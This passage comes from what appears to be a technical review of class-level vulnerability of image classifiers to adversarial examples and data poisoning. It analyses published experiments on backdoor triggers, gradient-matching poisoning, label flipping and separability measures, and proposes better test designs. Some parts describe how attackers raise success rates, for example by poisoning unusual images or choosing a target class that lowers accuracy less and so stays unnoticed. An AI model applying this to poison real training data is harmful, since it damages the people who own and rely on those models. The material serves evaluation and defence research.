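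These figures aren't class averages, because they leave out the 900 images of middling difficulty in each class. Before the exclusions, attacks on the 50 planes that were easiest to classify succeeded 47.28% of the time, and attacks on the 50 hardest succeeded 93.83% of the time, for an average of 70.6%. Attacks on the first 100 planes in the test set, which Xu and colleagues didn't select by difficulty, succeeded 78.94% of the time. Selecting images by difficulty therefore made planes look harder to poison than they are, and it may have had the opposite effect in other classes. To compare classes properly, a tester should attack randomly chosen images from each one.

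The results only partly match those for adversarial examples. Cats, dogs and deer are among the weakest classes in both. Birds had only 39.1% robust accuracy in the adversarially trained network that Tian and colleagues tested, but they are among the hardest images to poison. Cars were the most robust class in that network, but poisoning succeeds more often on cars with their hardest target class than on planes with their easiest. The networks and the choice of images differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is still a good reason not to rely on a per-class table for one kind of attack instead of testing the other.

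Xu and colleagues recommend reporting an attack's success rate on the images that are hardest to poison, which they call a worst-case evaluation. This is the worst case for the attacker, whereas the worst case for a model's owner is the image or class that is easiest to poison. An attack that fails on the hardest plane images may still succeed on nearly every cat image.

### Predicting vulnerability without an attack

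Few testers can train 72,000 models, so Xu and colleagues propose several measures that need only clean models. The first is *ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA), which they also used to choose the images above. It is the share of correct answers that an image receives over many training runs and at every stage of training:

$$\mathrm{EPA}(x) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[f_{m,n}(x)=y\right]$$

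$M$ is the number of training runs, $N$ is the number of epochs (passes through the training data), $f_{m,n}$ is the model from run $m$ after epoch $n$, and $y$ is the correct label. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used 100 runs of 40 epochs, so each image's score summarises 4,000 predictions. The idea is that an image whose predicted label keeps changing during training is probably close to a boundary between classes, so a little poison is enough to move it across.

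Of three car images, those with lower EPA were misclassified as intended more often. The attack succeeded in 22% of runs on the image with an EPA of 0.9988, 90% on the one with 0.6775, and 99% on the one with 0.0275. The pattern also held for a different network, VGG-13, where gradient matching succeeded 9% and 22% of the time on high-EPA images with two target classes, and every time on low-EPA images.

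A trained network's confidence is a poor substitute for EPA. Xu and colleagues compared two groups of plane images that the clean network classified with average confidence of at least 99.8%. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the group with an average EPA of 0.9955 and 91% of the time on the group with an average EPA of 0.9249, although the network was slightly more confident about the second group.

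A larger budget doesn't remove the difference either. For ten high-EPA images, raising the budget from 1% to 5% of the training set increased the attack success rate only from 64% to 73%. Attacks on ten low-EPA images already succeeded 70% of the time at a budget of 0.1%.

Most of this evidence compares extremes, and EPA is much less useful for ordinary images. For 200 randomly chosen plane images, its correlation with the success rate of gradient matching was only −0.144, accounting for about 2% of the variation. For another attack, Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511. Xu and colleagues describe the relationship as consistent, and its direction is, but a correlation of −0.144 is too weak to rank individual images.

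Computing EPA also requires the correct labels. The *dominant prediction score* does not, because it is the share of predictions that went to the most common label, whether or not that label was correct. An image that the models consistently mislabel therefore gets a high score and looks safe, although its EPA is close to zero. The most common label was correct for 99.55% of the fifth of CIFAR-10 test images with the highest scores, but for only 80.24% of the whole test set.

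Both of these scores are the same for every target class. To predict which target class is easiest, Xu and colleagues define the *poisoning distance*:

$$\delta = \min\left\{\eta > 0 : f(x;\, w_c - \eta\, g) = k\right\}, \qquad g = \nabla_w\, \ell(x, k;\, w_c)$$

Here $w_c$ stands for the weights of a clean network and $g$ for the gradient of the loss when the target class $k$ is treated as the correct label. The tester moves the weights a single step along the gradient and searches for $\delta$, the smallest step size $\eta$ that makes the network label the image $k$. The weights move by $\delta$ times the length of the gradient, so calling $\delta$ a "distance" is slightly misleading. Computing $\delta$ for all nine target classes takes 1.3 seconds per image and model and requires no training data.

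The other measure is a lower bound on the poison budget. It starts from the altered weights $w_p = w_c - \delta g$, which already produce the wrong label. Training on clean data would normally pull the network away from these weights, so the poison has to cancel that pull. A theorem by Lu, Kamath and Yu from 2023 shows that this requires a poison budget of at least

$$\tau = \max\left\{\frac{\langle w_p,\, g(D_c)\rangle}{W_c},\; 0\right\}$$

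where $g(D_c)$ is the average gradient over the clean training data at $w_p$, and $W_c$ is a constant that depends only on the number of classes. But $\tau$ is a bound for reaching one particular set of weights. An attacker can succeed with any weights that mislabel the image, so an attack may work with a smaller budget than $\tau$.

If the measures work, both $\delta$ and $\tau$ should be larger for the hardest target class than for the easiest. For each measure, this is true in eight of the ten source classes. The exceptions are cat for $\delta$, dog for $\tau$, and horse for both. Xu and colleagues explain the exceptions for cats and dogs by the small difference between their hardest and easiest target classes. That doesn't explain the exception for horses, where the difference is 18 points. Both measures were also right for cars, where the difference is only 7 points. Random guessing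 would get at least eight out of ten right about 5% of the time, so this comparison alone is modest evidence.

A second comparison is more favourable to $\delta$. For each of the 1,000 images, Xu and colleagues compared every pair of target classes, 36,000 pairs in total, and found that pairs with larger differences in success rate also had larger average differences in $\delta$. This is a tendency over many images, and it gives little information about how often $\delta$ identifies the easier target class for a single image.

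The published averages also give little reason to use $\delta$ for ranking *source* classes. A larger $\delta$ should mean that a class is harder to poison. With their hardest target classes, frogs have the largest average $\delta$ (0.137, compared with 0.119 for planes), but attacks on frogs succeeded 83% of the time and attacks on planes only 57%. Across all ten source classes, the correlation between average $\delta$ and success rate works out at −0.05 for the hardest target classes and −0.25 for the easiest. For $\tau$, the figures are −0.58 and −0.20. Ten classes are too few to rule out a real relationship between $\delta$ and success rate.

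EPA failed on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs with 500 training images in each of 200 classes. Xu and colleagues tested one source class with two target classes, using the gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope attacks.

| EPA of the images | Gradient matching, first target | Bullseye Polytope, first target | Gradient matching, second target | Bullseye Polytope, second target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
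| High | 66% | 72% | 78% | 59% |
| Middle | 84% | 63% | 94% | 69% |
| Low | 25% | 34% | 53% | 75% |

In three of the four columns, the images that should have been easiest to poison were the hardest. Xu and colleagues suspect that the network's predictions during training were erratic because it had too few images per class. They also used eight clean training runs instead of 100. Whatever the cause, anyone using EPA on a new dataset should first check it against a few real attacks, especially if the dataset has many classes.

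### Backdoors and the choice of target class

Gradient matching needs a new attack for every test image, whereas a backdoor attacker can reuse the same trigger. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who supplies the training images for one class and knows nothing about the other classes or the model. This could happen if a company collects pictures of plant species from a different supplier in each country. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the images and leaves their labels correct, so the target class is the one the attacker supplies.

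The main experiments attacked one class per dataset, but a further test compared four GTSRB classes of different sizes. The attacker added a trigger called SIG, a pattern of faint stripes, to 10% of the images in the target class. The last two columns show the success rates for two ways of choosing those images.

| Images in the target class | Poisoned images | Chosen at random | Chosen for being unusual |
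|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 150 | 48.07% | 57.12% |
| 900 | 90 | 43.87% | 44.70% |
| 300 | 30 | 1.66% | 24.36% |
| 150 | 15 | 16.30% | 27.75% |

Nguyen and colleagues had already published these figures in a 2024 preprint. With randomly chosen images, the success rate for the best target class is 29 times that for the worst. However, the number of poisoned images falls with class size, and the attacker had ten times as many in the largest class as in the smallest, so these figures don't show that the third class is naturally resistant.

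The number of poisoned images doesn't fully explain the differences in success rate either. The third class had twice as many as the fourth but a much lower success rate. In the largest class, raising the poisoned share from 5% to 20% increased the success rate only from 47.63% to 48.67%. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to run the comparison twice, once poisoning the same share of each class and once poisoning the same number of images in each. The tester would also have to retrain several times per class, since the table doesn't show how much the results vary between models.

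The last column shows that a class can look safe because the attack was weak, just as with adversarial examples. For this column, Nguyen and colleagues added the trigger to the images least like the rest of the target class. They measured this by each image's average distance from its 50 nearest neighbours in the internal representation of a network trained on other data. The classifier can't easily learn such images from their ordinary features, so it relies more on the trigger. This raised the success rate for the third class from under 2% to 24%. The order of the four classes stayed the same, but the most vulnerable class was now only 2.3 times as easy to attack as the least vulnerable.

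The choice of images can matter more than the choice of class. Nguyen and colleagues also tested Narcissus, an attack that optimises the trigger, by poisoning 25 CIFAR-10 images. It succeeded 13.06% of the time with typical images, 56.16% with randomly chosen ones and 89.65% with unusual ones. Comparing classes fairly therefore requires selecting images the same way in every class.

A class's measured vulnerability also depends on the trigger. When Nguyen and colleagues poisoned a random 10% of the target class, a small checkerboard patch succeeded 45.01% of the time with the first CIFAR-10 class as the target, but only 5.80% of the time with the largest GTSRB class. The stripes succeeded 60.54% and 48.07% of the time, respectively. A tester who used only the patch would have seriously underestimated the risk for the GTSRB class.

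Another attack shows much smaller differences between target classes. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, introduced Refool, which uses reflections like those on a glass window as the trigger. The attacker blends reflections of other pictures into 20% of the images in the target class. Liu and colleagues tested five target classes from GTSRB:

| Target class | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean test images |
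|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.67% | 86.30% |
| 1 | 87.98% | 81.75% |
| 2 | 89.74% | 85.48% |
| 3 | 90.83% | 85.75% |
| 4 | 91.81% | 81.29% |

The success rates differ by less than 4 points, but this doesn't contradict the results with stripes. Liu and colleagues removed all images less than 100 pixels high or wide, which left 13 of the 43 classes and 4,772 training images. The five classes may also have been closer in size than the four that Nguyen and colleagues chose for their different sizes. And with every success rate near 90%, there is little room for differences. But Refool succeeded only 38% of the time when Nguyen and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 with randomly chosen images.

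Overall accuracy, in the last column, varies more than the success rate. The network's accuracy was 87.40% without poison. The attack on class 0 lowered it by 1.1 points and the attack on class 4 by 6.1 points, although their success rates were almost identical. An attacker who wants to remain unnoticed would therefore prefer class 0. The table gives only overall accuracy, and Liu and colleagues plot a confusion matrix only for the attack on class 0, so it isn't clear which classes lost more accuracy in the other attacks.

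Success rates for target classes also depend on which test images are counted. Liu and colleagues define theirs as the share of test samples that the model labels as the target class after the reflections are added. Read literally, this includes images that already belong to the target class. Including them makes little difference when success rates are around 90%, but with ten equal classes, an attack that did nothing would have a success rate of about 10%. If class sizes differed, larger classes would look more vulnerable. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, avoided this problem by leaving the target class out of their attacked test set.

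Truong and colleagues used each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and five kinds of flower as the target. They tested each target once with every combination of four triggers and three network architectures, for a total of 180 runs. Some combinations of trigger and architecture had average success rates above 60%. However, the main comparison averages over all the target classes, which hides the differences between them. Truong and colleagues could easily have computed an average for each class from its 12 runs.

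Truong and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of backdoor poisoning. In one-to-one poisoning, all the poisoned images come from a single source class, while in many-to-one poisoning they come from every class except the target. Larger classes tend to contribute more images in many-to-one poisoning, which can skew a comparison between classes. When tulips were the target, the 90 poisoned images included about 29 dandelions and 20 sunflowers on average. If the trigger then worked better on dandelions, the reason might be that the network was trained on more dandelions with the trigger. To compare source classes, a tester should poison the same number of images from each and report the success rate for each class.

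### Flipped labels

Label flipping needs neither a trigger nor optimised images, so it is the simplest poisoning attack to test for every pair of source and target classes. Tolpegin and colleagues (2020) tested it in federated learning on only three of the 90 CIFAR-10 pairs, which is too few to rank the classes. With 10% of the participants malicious, the source class lost almost the same amount of accuracy in all three.

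Drops in accuracy aren't directly comparable with the success rates in the other experiments. If a poisoned model misclassifies a dog as a horse, the accuracy for dogs falls, but an attacker who wanted "cat" hasn't succeeded. If poisoning changes the model's prediction for a dog from "horse" to "cat", the attacker succeeds but accuracy stays the same. A tester should therefore save the whole confusion matrix for each poisoned model.

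There is even less evidence on models other than neural networks. The attack by Muñoz-González and colleagues on multi-class logistic regression, described earlier, aimed to make the classifier label 8s as 3s. They didn't repeat it for other pairs of digits, so it isn't clear whether 8 is unusually vulnerable.

### What a poison rate is a share of

Poisoning papers state their budgets in different ways. The table shows the main ones on a common scale, with some values calculated from dataset sizes.

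| Experiment | Budget as stated | Poisoned images | Share of one class | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1% of the whole set | 500 | equal to 10% | 1% |
| Xu and colleagues, TinyImageNet | 0.05% of the whole set | 50 | equal to 10% | 0.05% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, largest GTSRB class | 10% of the target class | 150 | 10% | 0.38% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, smallest GTSRB class | 10% of the target class | 15 | 10% | 0.04% |
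| Liu and colleagues, GTSRB class 0 | 20% of the target class | about 151 | 20% | 3.16% |
| Truong and colleagues, flowers | 10% of the target class | 67 to 98 | 10% | 1.7% to 2.5% |
| Tolpegin and colleagues, dogs as cats | 40% of participants | about 2,000 | 40% of the source class | 4% |

The last row assumes that all participants hold equal shares of the dog images. In federated learning, the share of malicious participants differs from the share of poisoned data, because the malicious participants relabel only one class.

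A budget of 10% of a class can therefore mean anything from 0.04% to 2.5% of the training set. Giving the number of poisoned images is not enough either. Nguyen and colleagues poisoned 150 images in the largest GTSRB class, and Liu and colleagues poisoned about 151 in class 0 of their smaller version of the dataset. The second attack altered twice the share of the target class and more than eight times the share of the whole training set. Its success rate was 92%, compared with 48% for the first, but the two attacks also used different triggers, networks and images, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the classes.

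## Finding out why a class is weak

A per-class score shows which class needs protection, but not what kind of protection it needs. Collecting more cat photographs won't help much if a network fails on cats because they look like dogs, and a better training method won't help much if a tenth of the cat labels are wrong. The table lists five possible causes, each with a first sign and a way to check for it.

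| Candidate cause | First sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to another class | Under attack, most errors go to one label | Remove the other class and retrain, then compare with removing an unrelated class |
| Greater spread within the class | The network's internal representations of the class vary widely | Replace the most unusual images with typical ones, in training and test sets, and retrain |
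| Fewer training samples | Unequal class counts | Cut all classes to the same size and retrain |
| Label noise | People disagree with many of the labels | Remove the disputed images and retrain, then compare with removing as many at random |
| Training method | The gap changes between models trained on the same data | Retrain on the same images with a different method |

A class can be weak for several reasons at once. Even when all classes have the same number of images, one may still have too few, because a more varied class may need more images than the others. In GTSRB, where class sizes differ, the backdoor results above mixed the effect of class size with that of the number of poisoned images.

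### Taking away the similar class

Tian and colleagues ran the removal check on CIFAR-10. In one adversarially trained network, the attack caused 200 of the 1,000 test cats to be classified as dogs. They deleted all dogs from the training set, retrained the network and attacked again. The attack now failed on 119 of those 200 cats, even though it could have found another wrong label for them, since an image near one class boundary is often near others too.

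Those 119 images account for 11.9 points of robust accuracy for cats. In the network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, cats were 27 points below the average class, so if nothing else changed, similarity to dogs would explain less than half of the shortfall. The true share could be larger or smaller, because Tian and colleagues counted only the cats that had been misclassified as dogs and not what happened to the other 800.

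The experiment also lacks a control. Tian and colleagues removed every class in turn, but each time they counted only the images that the attack had caused the model to classify as the removed class. So it is unclear how many of the 200 cat images would have become robust after removing the truck class, or after retraining on the same data with a new seed.

Another experiment by Tian and colleagues supports the link between cats and dogs without removing anything. When they cut the penalty weight in TRADES training from 6 to 0.5 for dogs only, robust accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs and rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats.

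Classes can also resemble each other in their backgrounds. Tian and colleagues noticed that the most robust cat images had plain white backgrounds, so they put a white background behind all 1,000 cat images in the test set. Robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. They also gave MNIST digits coloured backgrounds, and after adversarial training the network confused digits that shared a background. Backgrounds can affect robustness, but the cat experiment doesn't show that they explain the gap between classes. White backgrounds might help dogs just as much, or make the network label more dogs as cats.

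### Why adversarial training can widen a gap

In 2021, Xu and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for why greater spread within a class could matter more after adversarial training. They wanted to rule out a simpler explanation. Adversarial training usually lowers overall accuracy, so wider gaps between classes might just be a side effect of a worse model. They therefore looked for a setting where average accuracy changes little but the gap still grows. It has these assumptions:

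- There are two equally common classes, and each input consists of $d$ numbers.
- Both classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, centred on $-\eta$ in every coordinate for the compact class and $+\eta$ for the wide class.
- The spread, or standard deviation, is $\sigma$ in every direction for the compact class and $K\sigma$ for the wide class, with $K > 1$.
- The classifier is linear, and training finds the best possible one.
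- The attacker can change each number by up to $\varepsilon$, which is smaller than $\eta$.

The best classifier adds up the $d$ numbers and compares the sum with a threshold $t$. Sums below $t$ get the label of the compact class. The threshold with the lowest average clean error is

$$t(\eta) = K\sqrt{\frac{4d^2\eta^2}{(K^2-1)^2} + d\sigma^2\,\frac{2\ln K}{K^2-1}} \;-\; \frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,d\eta$$

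With this threshold, the wide class has the higher error. The strongest attack moves every input by $\varepsilon$ towards the other class, which has the same effect as moving the two centres to $\pm(\eta-\varepsilon)$. The threshold with the lowest robust error is therefore $t(\eta-\varepsilon)$. Since $t$ rises as $\eta$ falls, the threshold always moves towards the wide class. This raises the wide class's error on unattacked inputs and lowers the compact class's.

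Xu and colleagues also generated two-dimensional data of this kind and trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on it. Adversarial training moved the boundary towards the wide class in both models.

### A one-dimensional illustration

This example uses invented numbers. Class A has mean −2 and spread 1, class B has mean 2 and spread 2, and both are equally common. The classifier labels an input A if it is below the threshold $t$. With $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$, the clean errors are

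$$e_A(t) = 1-\Phi(t+2) \qquad\qquad e_B(t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-2}{2}\right)$$

The average error is lowest where the two classes are equally dense. If the threshold were anywhere else, a small step towards the less dense class would save more inputs than it lost. Setting the densities equal gives

$$e^{-(t+2)^2/2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-(t-2)^2/8}$$

Taking logarithms and multiplying by 8 turns this into $3t^2 + 20t + 6.455 = 0$. The solution between the two means is $t \approx -0.34$. (The other solution, −6.33, is a local maximum of the error.)

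Now suppose an attacker can move any input by 1. An A input becomes an error if it starts above $t-1$, and a B input if it starts below $t+1$. The robust errors are therefore

$$r_A(t) = 1-\Phi(t+1) \qquad\qquad r_B(t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-1}{2}\right)$$

These are the clean errors for classes with means −1 and 1. The same steps give $3t^2 + 10t - 2.545 = 0$, so the best threshold is now $t \approx 0.24$.

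| | Threshold −0.34 (least clean error) | Threshold 0.24 (least robust error) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error, A | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Clean error, B | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Clean error, average | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| Robust error, A | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Robust error, B | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| Robust error, average | 25.3% | 23.0% |

Moving the threshold widens the gap in clean error between the classes from 7.3 to 17.6 points, although the average rises by only 1.6. At the old threshold, the attack succeeds about equally often on both classes. The move lowers the average robust error by 2.3 points but leaves a gap of 24 points between the classes. An owner worried about an attacker who can choose the class would be better off with the old threshold, which was set without considering the attack.

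The cause is that, after the attack, A inputs are twice as dense as B inputs around −0.34, so moving the threshold slightly to the right classifies about two more A inputs correctly for each additional B input it misclassifies. If both classes had a spread of 1, both thresholds would be 0 and there would be no gap.

(Xu and colleagues state that the threshold always stays on the compact class's side of the midpoint. It doesn't here, since 0.24 is above 0, but their conclusion only requires the threshold to move in the right direction.)

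The example shows that unequal spread is enough to widen a gap when the classifier has only one threshold to move. It doesn't prove that greater spread makes cats weak in a deep network, which can bend its boundary differently around each class, learns from a limited number of images, and usually has more than two classes to separate. Nobody knows whether photographs of cats differ from photographs of cars in the way class B differs from class A.

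The argument's prediction that the compact class will have fewer clean errors after adversarial training also fails on real images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Xu and colleagues, clean errors rose even for cars and ships, the two easiest classes. At least part of the change in deep networks is a general loss of accuracy, which the argument leaves out.

### How much poison a group can withstand

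The distance between classes also affects how much poison an attacker needs. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) measured this on 1,430 artificial datasets, each with two classes of points in a plane. They varied the distance between the class centres and the share of points with randomly assigned labels, and trained a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a straight line.

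They then divided each dataset into 16 clusters and attacked the points with the negative label in one cluster at a time. They call each of these groups a subpopulation. The attack difficulty is the smallest number of poison points that made the model misclassify at least half of the subpopulation's points, divided by the number of clean training points.

On average, attacks needed more poison when the classes were further apart and fewer labels were random. In a poorly separated dataset, the hardest to attack of four illustrated subpopulations took 70 poison points for 2,000 clean ones, or 3.5%. In a well-separated dataset, the four examples took from just over 5% to just under 36%. When classes overlap, many points lie close to the decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary is enough to misclassify them.

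These averages leave out 9,591 of the 21,908 subpopulations because the clean model already misclassified at least half of each. Such groups need no poison and are probably most common in noisy or overlapping data, so including them would strengthen the trend.

Each subpopulation that Rose and colleagues attacked was part of a single class, and the attacker could succeed while the model still classified the rest of that class correctly. To make a model misclassify half of a whole class, the attacker may have to shift the boundary much further, so the figures of 3.5% and 36% aren't estimates for classes. The effect of overlap is likely to carry over to classes, but these experiments don't test that.

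Attack difficulty varied widely across subpopulations in well-separated data. It was strongly correlated with the *model loss difference*, but not with a subpopulation's size or the clean model's accuracy or loss on it. To compute this difference, Rose and colleagues generated models that misclassify at least half of the subpopulation, took the one with the lowest loss on the clean data, and subtracted the clean model's loss on the same data. A small difference means that the model can get this group wrong without doing much worse on everything else, so the clean data do little to counteract the poison.

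The same measure worked on Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Two groups of women in clerical jobs were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. Attacking the group recorded as "not in family" required poison equal to 7% of the clean data, while attacking the group recorded as "unmarried" required only 2%. Perfect clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much poison a group can withstand.

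A tester could compute a similar loss difference for each pair of source and target classes. Larger classes would tend to look harder to poison because misclassifying more images adds more loss. The tester should therefore compare classes of equal size.

### Separation, spread and size

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, studied attackers who add poison to raise a linear classifier's overall error. The classifier gives each input $x$ the score $w\cdot x + b$, where $w$ is its list of weights. Suya and colleagues reduce the problem to three measures along the direction of $w$:

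$$\mathrm{Sep} = |m_+ - m_-| \qquad \mathrm{SD} = \sqrt{p_+ s_+^2 + p_- s_-^2} \qquad \mathrm{Size} = \max_{x\in C} w\cdot x - \min_{x\in C} w\cdot x$$

Here $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the average values of $w\cdot x$ in the two classes, $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the standard deviations, and $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the class shares. $C$ is the set of points the attacker may add, which for images might be every image with pixel values between 0 and 1. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes all three measures but no predicted labels, so Suya and colleagues use the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. Higher ratios should mean more resistance to poisoning.

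The reasoning rests on an upper bound:

$$\text{error after poisoning} \;\le\; L_{\text{clean}} + \epsilon\,\ell(\mathrm{Size})$$

$L_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean classifier's loss on clean data, $\epsilon$ is the poison budget as a share of the clean set, and $\ell(\mathrm{Size})$ limits how much loss one poison point can cause. Well-separated, compact classes keep the first term small, and a small permitted range keeps the second term small. The bound is loose. For telling 1s from 7s with a 3% budget, a closely related calculation puts the upper limit on error at about 20%, but the best known attack reached only 3.6%.

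The table gives results for support vector machines at that budget. Dogfish contains photographs of dogs and fish, and Enron contains ordinary emails and spam.

| Dataset | Clean error | Increase after poisoning | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1s and 7s | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4s and 9s | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
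| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Unlike clean error, both ratios largely follow the damage from poisoning, but they cover only the test points that the clean model classified correctly. On all test points, Sep/SD for Adult falls to 1.45, close to the 1.15 for Enron, although poisoning did ten times as much damage to Enron. Suya and colleagues say that the ratios computed on all points match the final error better than they match the increase in error.

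They claim only a correlation, but they also tried changing each ratio for the 1s and 7s. Doubling the permitted range of pixel values lowered Sep/Size from 0.23 to 0.12 without affecting Sep/SD, and the damage grew from 2.4 to 3.6 points. This test is hypothetical, since real images can't have pixel values in the added range. They then replaced digits far from the boundary with copies of digits close to it. In the most extreme version, Sep/SD fell to 4.55, Sep/Size again fell to 0.12, and the damage reached 8.1 points. Since Sep/Size is 0.12 in both cases, the lower Sep/SD probably accounts for most of the difference between 3.6 and 8.1 points.

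For more than two classes, Suya and colleagues compare each class with every other class separately, keep the lowest separation for each class, and report the lowest of these values. Combining the other classes into one group would hide the weakest pair. In their test on the internal representations of two small networks, CIFAR-10 looked about as separable as MNIST, although the networks had about 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and over 99% on MNIST. A tester looking for weak classes should keep the value for each class instead of only the lowest.

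With a support vector machine, the lowest Sep/SD was 2.23 for all ten MNIST digits and 6.25 for 1s and 7s alone. Poisoning raised the error by 8.0 points on all ten digits, compared with 2.4 on 1s and 7s. This fits the theory, but it compares whole datasets. Suya and colleagues didn't test whether poisoning does the most harm to the class with the lowest Sep/SD.

For neural networks, the ratios were computed from the internal representation. They correctly indicated whether MNIST or CIFAR-10 was more vulnerable when both used similar small networks, but not when a larger network was used for CIFAR-10. The larger network had higher ratios than the small MNIST network (6.36 against 4.58 for Sep/SD, and 0.24 against 0.10 for Sep/Size), which should have meant it was less vulnerable, but poisoning raised its error by 13.7 points, compared with 9.6 for MNIST. The ratios are therefore unreliable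 for comparing different architectures.

### Does the weakness belong to the data?

Tian and colleagues found that cat was the weakest class in every combination of defence and attack they tested, and concluded that the data play an important part in the differences between classes. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, because if each of their four networks had a randomly chosen weakest class, all four would agree only once in 1,000 times.

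But the 20 combinations are much weaker evidence than 20 separate studies. They come from only four networks, all with the same architecture, the same training images and some form of adversarial training. The attacks also used the same test images. Cats could be weak because of how cats look, the particular photographs in CIFAR-10, or something that all four training methods do.

Results from Xu and colleagues help separate these explanations. Cats and dogs already had the highest clean errors after normal training, so the ranking of the classes didn't come entirely from adversarial training. But the gap in clean accuracy between classes was much wider after adversarial training on the same images. The data seem to strongly influence which classes are weak, and the training method seems to strongly influence how much weaker they are.

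For poisoning, Suya and colleagues provide direct evidence that the data don't fully explain why a class is weak. They trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, keeping the photographs and labels the same but using internal representations from several networks. Poisoning did less damage with deeper networks and longer training, and the correlation between the damage and each of the two ratios, Sep/SD and Sep/Size, was −0.98. When the networks had never seen trucks or ships, the correlations were −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size. These correlations are imprecise because there were so few networks, but the same two classes clearly became harder to poison when their representation improved.

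A better test of the data explanation would use other photographs, such as those in STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. If networks were trained on each dataset and tested on both, and cats were still the weakest class, the weakness would probably come from cats in general rather than from one set of photographs. Using a defence unrelated to adversarial training would also help rule out a shared effect of the training method.

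### An experiment that separates the causes

The design below extends the removal experiment to other possible reasons why the cat class in CIFAR-10 is weak. Each row is a separate training set.

| Training set | What it changes |
|---|---|
| All ten classes | nothing (the baseline) |
| No dogs | removes a similar class |
| No trucks | removes an unrelated class |
| Half of the images in every class | reduces the number of samples equally |
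| No cats with disputed labels | removes label noise, but also some cats |
| The same number of cats removed at random | removes only cats |

The tester adversarially trains five networks on each set, 30 in all, and attacks the same test cats every time. The effect of similarity is the robust accuracy for cats when dogs are removed minus the robust accuracy for cats when trucks are removed. Both sets have nine classes and 45,000 images, so the difference can't be explained by fewer possible wrong labels or less training data. If robust accuracy for cats has a standard deviation of 2 points between networks, the margin of error for this difference is about ±2.9 points.

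Halving the number of samples in every class tests whether the cat class has too few. If cats lose much more robust accuracy than the other classes, more cat photographs would probably help. If the classes differ in size, the tester would first cut each one to the size of the smallest. The effect of label noise is the difference between the last two rows.

To test the effect of the training method, the tester repeats the experiment with a different one. An undefended network needs a much smaller perturbation limit to avoid a floor effect. Spread is harder to isolate on real photographs, since replacing unusual cats with typical ones may also remove the cats that look most like dogs. The experiment on 1s and 7s had the same difficulty, because changing the spread also changed Sep/Size.

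Rose and colleagues generated their own data, so they could vary class separation and label noise independently. Tian and colleagues used real photographs, but their removal experiment covers only part of the second row and does not include the comparison in the third.

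## Generating class-balanced sets of adversarial and poisoned samples

To compare classes, or to test why one is weak, a tester needs a known number of attacked samples from every class. An untargeted attack on a random batch of images usually ends at the nearest wrong class, so a few pairs of source and target class account for most of the samples and other pairs have almost none. To build a class-balanced set, the tester fixes a quota for each class or pair in advance.

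### Where untargeted attacks end up

Tian and colleagues' results for cats, given earlier, show how uneven the outcome can be. The first row below scales their 1,000 attacked cats down to 180, and the second shows a plan with 20 attacks aimed at each of the nine wrong classes.

| | Dog | Frog | Deer | Bird | Horse | Four vehicle classes | Still cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels after 180 untargeted attacks | 46 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 17 | 47 |
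| Attacks aimed at each label | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | – |

In the first row, about four cat images end up in each vehicle class. That is too few for a tester to tell whether "truck" is hard to reach or the attack just reached "dog" first.

The problem is worse with more classes. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) created adversarial examples on one network and recorded how other networks labelled them. Of the 289,244 examples that fooled another network, about 71% received one of the four wrong labels that had ranked highest for the unaltered image. Among examples made from dogs and other canines, 84.6% were mistaken for another canine. Canines make up 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so evenly spread errors would have given about 13%. Among examples made from birds, 71.4% were mistaken for another bird, compared with about 6%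 for an even spread.

Choosing a target class doesn't solve this if the tester creates the examples on one network and uses them on another. Ozbulak and colleagues note that, on the second network, targeted examples are far more likely to cause some error than to produce the intended label. The tester should therefore record both the intended label and the label the tested model gave.

Ozbulak and colleagues also question whether mistaking one dog breed for a similar one should count as a successful attack. That depends on how much harm the error does, and a table of results for each pair of classes lets readers exclude such errors if they don't matter.

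A test set that omits some pairs of source and target classes may miss the weakest pair. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *FERD* that a small network was much easier to fool into labelling images of class 0 as class 9 than as any other class. Some training methods now use this kind of information. For example, *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) tracks both the vulnerable source classes and the target classes to which their images are wrongly assigned.

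### When the choice of targets changes the attack itself

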